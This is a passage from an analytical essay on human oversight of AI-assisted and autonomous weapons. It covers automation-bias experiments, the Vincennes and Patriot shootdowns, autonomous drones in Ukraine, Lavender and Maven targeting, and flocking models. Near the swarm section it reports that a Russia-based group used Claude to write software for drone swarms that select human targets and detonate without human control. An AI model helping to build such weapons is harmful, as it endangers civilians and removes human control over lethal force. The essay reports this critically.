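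Some designers propose that people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, so judging first can't be enough by itself. The West Point cadets also answered first, but few of them changed their answers. Judging first does leave a record of disagreements, which lets a commander see how often reviewers change their minds and whether they were right to. Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as a compulsory pause for thought or advice that appears only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals, which lacks the time pressure of responding to a missile.

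Explanations change how people treat a machine's advice, though not necessarily for the better. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information removed the gap between human and AI advice. According to the copy of the abstract on Schneier on Security, explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. But a persuasive explanation can lead people to approve a bad strike as well as a good one. Researchers can test for this by scoring responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, as *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does for people who use AI to detect attacks on drones' computer systems. One score measures how well people use correct advice after getting the answer wrong, and the other measures how well they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. If an explanation raises the first score and lowers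 the second, it has made people more likely to follow the advice whether or not it is right.

Planting errors is one way to deal with the rarity of real ones. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage so that screeners regularly have something to find. This might help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Drills could likewise include false recommendations for a weapon's supervisor to catch. Planting them in live operations would be dangerous, because a missed test could lead to a real shot and a supervisor who suspects a test may hesitate over a real target. None of the targeting experiments described here tried the method.

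The design of the display also affects how well people catch mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. The contrast between Holbrook's participants and the cadets suggests that the most promising change would be to show supervisors the raw evidence alongside the machine's label and give them time to look at it. This would not work when people cannot interpret the sensor data or when an incoming missile is seconds away.

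### From the laboratory to combat

Experiments on students and civilian volunteers can show how human attention works. Professional pilots failed in the same ways as students, so there is little reason to think that soldiers wouldn't. But the percentages from these experiments may not hold for soldiers in the field. A volunteer who classifies aircraft for 12 minutes hasn't had months of successful use in which to become complacent. He also isn't tired or frightened, and he has no commander waiting for an answer. The Australian cadets complained that their clips lacked urgency.

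Real stakes could make people trust a machine more or less. Holbrook's participants were less willing to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than one that it was hostile, and the Israeli personnel were most wary of the AI when many bystanders could die. Both findings suggest some reluctance to kill on a machine's recommendation. But an air-defence crew may die if it holds fire, which gives it a strong reason to believe a warning. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could also require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. The fault would then lie with the organisation, and a test of individuals would miss it.

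Military trials could fill some of these gaps if they included wrong AI recommendations and counted how many the operators stopped. In a four-day US Air Force exercise in 2025, AI software helped operators choose targets faster and with less mental effort, according to TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025). Both results could also mean that operators checked the recommendations less.

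It would also have to include a veto. In all of the targeting experiments described here, the person had to make a choice, as they would if each attack needed their approval. Kahn and colleagues say that they could not measure errors of omission, because their participants could not correct anything until they had received advice. The best evidence about supervisors who must act to stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead therefore still comes from experiments in which people watched clock faces and engine gauges.

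## What went wrong with supervised weapons already in service?

Detailed public records exist for two accidents involving trained crews who thought they were under attack. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its captain approved the attack, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in at least one case the battery was in automatic mode.

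### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Its air route passed almost directly over the ship. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found large differences between the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

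| | Data in the Aegis system | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Mode II, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide air route, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the usual path and moving to attack |

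Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. The system's data on the aircraft fitted an airliner, but an operator had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". CSET therefore overstates what the system did when it writes that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

The identification error began with equipment that an operator had to aim by hand. The sailor in charge of identification aimed a friend-or-foe query at the airliner as it left the airport, then did not adjust the aim for almost 90 seconds. The aim did not follow the aircraft, so he was soon querying the airport instead. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied with a military code, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's main computer never attached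 that code to the airliner, but the sailor had already announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small console displays. A petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty also thought he might have read out the aircraft's decreasing distance, which others mistook for its altitude. The captain's air defence adviser had the correct altitude on a display in front of him but passed on the false report without checking it. He said he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors.

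This is almost the reverse of automation bias, because the crew believed one another over correct data from the machine. It also shows the limits of showing people raw evidence, which looked like the most promising remedy in the experiments, because the people who needed the evidence did not look at it even though it was available.

They had little time to do so. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the first radar contact. He had known about the possible threat for about four minutes, and General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide. For most of that time he was concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell from the desks.

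The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, and Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that either mistake decided the outcome, since an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was still closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. He argued that the captain had every right to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came." If Crowe is right, requiring a person's approval protected the airliner little more than a veto would have, because that person was expected to approve firing unless evidence of innocence arrived in time.

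The crew of USS Sides, another American warship about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. The ship's captain judged the aircraft harmless, and some of his crew recalled recognising it as a regular civilian flight. His better judgement may have owed a lot to his safer position, since Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

### The Tornado

Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no general air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

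On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent a friend-or-foe query, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), the summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The crew had trained on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the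 codes for the unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted signal had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry also blamed the rules of engagement, the aircraft's routing, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without a working signal.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but considered the rules part of the cause.

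It is unclear whether the crew approved this shot or merely failed to stop it. The British summary uses "autonomously" to mean that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that it fired by itself. It also describes a crew who decided and then launched, which suggests semi-automatic mode. CSET reports that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 incidents. But the Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", and Hawley writes of batteries remaining in automatic mode after the Tornado was lost.

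The Defense Science Board found three general shortfalls. The encrypted friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved 9 engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

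To see why that last mismatch matters, suppose Patriot recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Across 41,000 flights, it would raise about 4 false alarms and 9 real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that trusted every alarm would shoot down about four friendly aircraft, even though the system classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.

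### Did connected batteries cause the F/A-18 loss?

On 2 April, a Patriot interceptor killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. An officer had ordered the launchers from standby to ready, and a battery in automatic mode fired at once. Hawley attributes the shot to a false missile track caused by radar interference. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile, it switched on its own seeker and found the jet. Hawley doubts the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

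Central Command's summary gives a different impression. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The summary gave no reason for the mistake. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he led the Army's later work on the human causes of the shootdowns. But he published it 14 years after the events, and there is little in the public record to check it against.

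According to the television station CBS-11 (2004), an Army briefing that was briefly on a public website recorded that false missile tracks had already appeared at a Patriot battery in Jordan before the invasion. The briefing also recorded a failure to share that information.

Interference therefore probably contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, but the evidence does not establish that batteries passed false tracks to one another. Two batteries could report the same non-existent missile because one sent its track to the other, because their radars interfered with each other, or because an outside signal affected both. The first two would be faults of the connected system and might never appear in a battery operating alone, whereas an outside signal could fool a single battery. Identifying the cause would require time-stamped radar data and a log of messages between the batteries. The Defense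 Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes, and its full report is classified.

The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the danger came from combining settings in different parts of the system. The automatic setting was at the batteries, the standby setting was at the launchers, and the order came from battalion headquarters. Both settings worked as designed, so someone who tested them separately could have missed the danger. But this was an interaction between people, procedures and machines, and does not show that the batteries' computers misled one another.

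The public accounts give no figure for the time available before launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight, since the crew acted as the Army had trained them to.

In all three shootdowns, the lack of a reply counted against the target or at least did not clear it. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, the Tornado's transponder did not reply, and the missile in the third case did not exist, so it could not identify itself as friendly.

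### How the Army and Navy prepared their crews

Aegis and Patriot offer similar levels of automation, from manual target identification to automatic fire that people can stop. CSET therefore uses them to compare how two organisations manage much the same technology.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. Training relied on rote drills and taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, which had gained a strong reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army also trained crews less after that war and staffed them with less experienced people. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills crews needed to track aircraft.

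The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help to identify each Aegis target, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual warned that friend-or-foe equipment might malfunction. CSET concludes that the Army tended to rely on the machine and the Navy on human judgement, and that neither approach eliminated accidents.

That contrast is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. The Navy manual dates from 1991, so it isn't evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. It also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct reply, which is not a cautious default. The two services were also preparing for different threats. The Army had a better reason to prefer automatic fire because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond.

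*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on design. It argues that armed forces often ask operators for their views only after developers have settled the main features of the software. In it, Hawley recalls that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money. The article also describes how a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991, because its timing software became less precise the longer it ran without a break. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. The design explanation fits the Vincennes displays and Patriot's broad missile criteria well. But the article rests on four cases, three of them accidents,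 so it can't show how often badly designed software causes no accident.

### What changed afterwards

After the loss of Flight 655, Fogarty recommended letting Aegis crews show altitude on the large screens, and studying a way to make the friend-or-foe query follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted exercises in which some drones flew like airliners among simulated attackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the US Defense Secretary said the Navy would modify its displays and test operators psychologically. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but his superiors withdrew it, and nobody was disciplined.

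After the Tornado was lost, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its friend-or-foe signal with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot. The Army added oversight to its firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's labels. Hawley considered the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong the most important change. But in 2017 he wrote that training was not much longer than before, and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

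On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both crew members ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, some of them systemic, and a near miss on a second jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. During that time, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Having the authority to halt an attack didn't ensure that anyone would use it promptly, whatever mode the ship was using.

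### What accident investigations can prove

Investigators can often establish what a machine recorded, but not what a person noticed. The Vincennes tapes preserved the aircraft's altitude second by second and the buttons that many operators pressed, but not what the captain and his two senior officers did at their consoles. Memory is a poor substitute for such records. One supervisor was sure he had seen the aircraft at 7,800 feet before the missiles hit, but Fogarty matched that figure to the wreck of the airliner falling towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

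Investigators can also find a cause without being able to say how much it mattered. The British inquiry concluded that a working encrypted signal would have prevented the attack on the Tornado and that a delay would "probably" have done so, but it did not weight its eight factors. Investigators may have institutional reasons to emphasise some causes over others. American officers investigated an American ship in 1988, and Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran. In the F/A-18 case, the military took more than 20 months to release its report, according to a Thomas Ricks article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

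We can't tell from a few accidents how often supervision fails. Patriot engaged 9 ballistic missiles and 2 friendly aircraft in 2003, so 18% of its engagements were against its own side. But it engaged only about one in every 20,000 coalition flights. Neither figure measures how well the crews judged targets, because neither includes the false alarms that they recognised and rejected. American ships issued 150 challenges in the Gulf in the month before Flight 655 was shot down. Fogarty reports that only two were to commercial aircraft, but similarly doesn't report how many nearly ended in a shot. To compare approval with supervision, armed forces would need to record the bad attacks that people stopped, which rarely lead to an accident investigation.

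## How much human control is there over the weapons used today?

In most drone strikes today, a person picks the target. CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the only way either side has used machine vision at scale is to lock a drone onto a target its operator has already chosen, which keeps a human in the loop.

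In a few reported cases, the weapon may have done more:

| Reported use | What people chose | What the weapon may have chosen | Who could stop it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Unclear | Its target | Disputed | A UN panel's report |
| Near Bakhmut, Ukraine, 2024 | The area | Soldiers and vehicles to attack | Nobody | One drone maker's statements |
| Russia's V2U drone, by 2025 | Unclear | Its target | A pilot, if it carries a working modem | Ukrainian study of captured drones |
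| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, July 2026 | A petrol station | An object there, such as a propane tank | Nobody | Ukrainian study of wreckage, partly checked by reporters |

The Libyan case is the oldest and the least clear. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) reports that a UN panel wrote that Turkish-made drones "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The drone was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel's wording describes the drones' capabilities rather than a particular attack, and it is unclear whether they killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator must order each attack.

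### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier without human involvement after launch. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. The drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked what they found. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The people who launched the drones controlled where and when they went, much like the crew of a Harpy, although a Harpy searches for radar transmitters rather than people.

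Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence that anyone died this way, according to UNITED24 Media, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed them. The drones sent back no video. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The pilots saw only the aftermath, so they could not know what each drone had aimed at or whether any had attacked the wrong target. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to advertise what Ukrainian drones can do, but he was describing something that his government does not officially allow.

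Ukraine's defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages, UNITED24 Media reports. Small Wars Journal instead describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception, but such a ban is hard to reconcile with the now common use of automatic lock-on. In October 2026, Ukrainian military officials still said that people decide when to use lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026). Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, though nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Both statements can be true only if the rule exempts tests or if a person still confirms the target that the AI selects.

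### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone to that station. Ukrainian specialists believe that the drone chose its own target in the last stretch of its flight and that its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

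The deaths are certain, but investigators inferred the drone's autonomy from the wreckage. They found a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, so nobody could have called the drone off. A drone flying to a stored location would not need an antenna either, so this doesn't prove that AI was choosing the target. The stronger evidence came from the unencrypted onboard computer, which held images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

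Those investigators were working with the Ukrainian authorities, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The New York Times checked some of their account. Its reporters photographed computer modules in the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, and the American chip maker Nvidia confirmed that the modules were its own. But Nvidia sells this module for robotics at a few hundred dollars, and the module could run navigation software as easily as targeting software. Meduza also points out that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

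Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, the people died because the drone could not fly round a building, not because the AI mistook them for propane tanks. A pilot with a working link might have steered away or given up the attack, but might also have hit the tanks and killed more people. So the case shows the danger of a weapon that nobody can stop, but reveals little about how well AI recognises targets.

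*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) draws a legal objection from the same facts, that it is hard to say who intended the deaths because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This understates what the operators decided, since they also chose a petrol station in a city, where they could expect to find civilians.

### The V2U and the meaning of "fully autonomous"

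In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain, so it depends little on satellites. According to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), the directorate described its key feature as the ability "to autonomously search for and select targets" and said that Russian forces were already using the drone near Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine.

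Accounts differ on whether a person can control Russia's V2U drone in flight. CSIS (2026) cites Ukrainian analysis that intercepted V2Us lacked the components an operator would need to control them. But CUAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built with foreign components* reports that a pilot can fly the V2U by video over the mobile phone network, through a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. Russia may have built versions with and without the modem. Even if a captured drone has one, its parts alone would not show whether a human was in the loop during its attack.

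Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* casts doubt on whether the V2U could recognise every target equally well. Armoured vehicles and howitzers look unlike anything else near the front, so software can learn to detect them. But both armies move many of their soldiers in civilian vehicles, which a camera can identify as military only if it records uniformed people getting in. To hit much of the military traffic, a drone would have to attack cars, and it would kill civilians as a result.

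CSIS has drawn conflicting conclusions from this evidence. In April 2026 it judged that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Its July analysis, *Defining Autonomy*, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where *edge* means on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. The analysis also warns that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

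Part of the difference comes from the word "true". CSIS reserves it for a machine that receives a goal and then plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and chooses how to strike. The drones near Bakhmut received a search area and the one in Zaporizhzhia received a destination, so neither clearly meets that standard. But a weapon can fall short of it and still be autonomous in the ordinary sense, as Kokhanovskyy's drones were if his account is accurate. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify, because its operators could argue that the tanks at one station were a "specific target group" they had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. Neither definition reconciles CSIS's two uses of "fully autonomous", and the analysis would have been clearer if CSIS had specified which functions the V2U performs alone.

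The reports also differ on casualties. CSIS wrote in April that Russia had kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, but its senior fellow Kateryna Bondar said the first documented civilian deaths from an autonomous Russian drone were in Zaporizhzhia. Both may be right, because casualties include the wounded.

### Software that assigns targets

A person's control also depends on decisions that software makes before any weapon takes off. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck under some trees. Software compares the film with satellite images, labels the truck a rocket launcher and puts it on a shared map. It then finds the nearest available attack drone and sends the coordinates to its pilot. The pilot sees a truck in the right place and approves the attack. This weapon has a human in the loop, but the pilot has mainly checked that the drone is aiming at the truck on the map. The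 software, or perhaps another person, had already decided that the truck was a rocket launcher. If the label is wrong, it misleads every unit that relies on the map.

Ukraine's version of the shared map is called Delta. CSIS traces it to a digital map that volunteers began in 2016 to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It now combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who send sightings to a chatbot. It uses AI to analyse live video, helps distinguish friend from foe and keeps drones out of one another's way. Ukraine needs such a system because it uses about 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use civilian-developed software called Glaz/Groza.

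Sharing information in this way can prevent wrongful attacks as well as spread them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked the wider air picture that Delta is supposed to provide. But agreement between several screens is reassuring only if they draw on separate evidence. If ten units see the same wrong label, their agreement adds no evidence that the label is right.

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a formal, long-term military programme and, in effect, the core of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces. According to CSIS, Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and does not yet plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time. Each service is also building its own software on top of Maven or beside it. In both countries, people still give the order to attack. CSIS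 expects the software to start selecting and engaging targets itself soon, and wants the legal definition of an autonomous weapon to include such software.

Such software lets a small staff process more targets. A 2024 study by Emelia Probasco for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described how about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to attack or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. This figure comes from a goal for the whole corps, not from measured decision times, but it suggests how little scrutiny each target might get.

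### Gaza and Iran

The best-known claim about how briefly people review AI's suggestions comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that rated how likely men in Gaza were to belong to armed groups and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. The officers said they did this although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

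The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Several officers gave detailed accounts, but outsiders have no logs to check them against. *Black Box Warfare* found that Israeli personnel were wary of AI, but this doesn't contradict the officers, whose commanders may have expected quick approvals anyway.

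If the 20-second figure is accurate, it can't be excused in the same way as a snap decision on a warship facing an incoming missile, because a list of suspected militants can be reviewed without that kind of deadline. For example, 20 analysts working eight hours a day could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 names and finish in about 39 days. Commanders who allowed only 20 seconds per name would be making a choice about staffing and tempo.

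Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, goes further and calls the human-in-the-loop standard "a nonsensical argument". He told UNITED24 Media that operators almost always come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. Such pressure is plausible, but his conclusion is too strong, because most of the West Point cadets resisted the AI's wrong advice.

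The same issue arose in the United States during its 2026 war with Iran. According to Small Wars Journal, American forces may use AI to detect, identify or prioritise targets, but a person makes the final decision to attack. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

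A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has become part of this debate, but neither the strike nor the controversy about it shows that AI selected the school. Proof that American forces used Maven during the campaign would not show this either, because a person can propose a target before it passes through such software. Software might have mislabelled the building, or people might have relied on an outdated record or entered the wrong coordinates. To determine AI's role, investigators would need to establish who or what first proposed the target, which data supported the proposal, and what the person who approved it saw and for how long. Without that information, the case is not evidence that AI failed or that it was blameless.

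### The American build-up

The United States is preparing to use far more of these weapons. In late 2025, the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to replace Replicator, an earlier effort to buy cheap drones in large numbers. The group began with a budget of $225 million, according to CSIS, and the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Congress may not approve the full request, and much of the money would buy drones that might not select their own targets.

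On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

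The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", meaning American weapons should cost less than what they destroy. Neither aim requires removing people from decisions. But giving each weapon its own pilot is expensive, so a commander whose success depends on fielding many cheap weapons has an incentive to make each person supervise more of them.

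### Do any of these weapons coordinate?

Both Small Wars Journal and Castellanos-Jankiewicz call the ten drones near Bakhmut a swarm, but Kokhanovskyy's published statements describe each drone attacking whatever it saw, which they could do without exchanging any information. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. On that evidence, both groups could have been salvos rather than swarms.

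The V2U is a more serious candidate, because drones can detect one another visually without using radio. CSIS reports that groups of V2Us used visual markings for "swarm-like coordination". Calibre Defence describes seven that reportedly circled a village before diving, with wing markings said to help them recognise one another. Visual recognition would explain how they stayed together despite jamming. But seven drones with the same route, stored images and target software might also circle the same village and dive without reacting to one another. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treats a swarm capability only as a possibility. Much better evidence would be code that changes one drone's course when its camera detects another's markings, or footage of the other drones filling a gap after one crashed.

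Russian developers have tried to build such coordination. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that a small freelance group had used its Claude model to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a shared memory for the swarm and coordination software designed to keep working if parts of the system failed. Each drone would carry a small language model to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The system could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human involvement. The developers trained it on captured battlefield footage from Ukraine and used coordinates in the Donetsk region for a demonstration strike. They claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. The project was still in development, and Anthropic's findings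 don't show that anyone used the software in combat.

In the clearest case of drones coordinating in combat, people chose the targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from Swarmer more than a hundred times, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. Soldiers picked the target area, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. This is a real swarm, though very small. The evidence that any army has fielded a group of drones that both coordinates and chooses its own targets is much weaker, and depends mainly on how one interprets the markings on the V2U's wings.

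## How can a group of weapons behave in ways nobody programmed?

A group of weapons can do this even if every member follows a few simple rules, as long as the members react to one another. The best-known demonstration comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without plotting each bird's path by hand. He gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in order of priority:

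1. Avoid colliding with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their speed and heading.
3. Stay close to them.

Each boid reacts only to neighbours within a set distance, and most strongly to the closest. Boids released near one another soon fly as a flock, though if they start too close together they first burst outwards. A flock that meets an obstacle can split in two, although no rule tells it to. This happens because a boid that still has neighbours beside it does not react when the rest of the flock turns away.

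Reynolds chose the starting positions at random, but after that the simulation was deterministic, so the same start always produced the same flight. He still couldn't foresee what a set of rules would produce, and as deadlines approached he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own".

In an earlier version, each boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock instead of the centre of its neighbours. A widely scattered flock then converged on one point all at once. A designer who gave every drone a complete shared map might cause a rush like the one to the farmyard, even though each drone would be better informed.

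### A threshold between order and disorder

*Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, 1995) reduced flocking to a single rule. Points move across a flat surface at constant speed. At each step, every point takes the average heading of all points within a fixed radius, itself included, plus a random error. The researchers varied the size of the error, called noise, and the density of the points.

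They measured how well the group agreed on a direction with an *order parameter*, which is the length of the average heading vector:

v_a = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| ÷ (N × v)

Here N is the number of points, v is their common speed and v₁ to v_N are their individual velocities. If four drones fly north, east, south and west, their velocities cancel out and the order parameter is 0. If two fly north and two fly east, it is 0.71. If all four fly the same way, it is 1.

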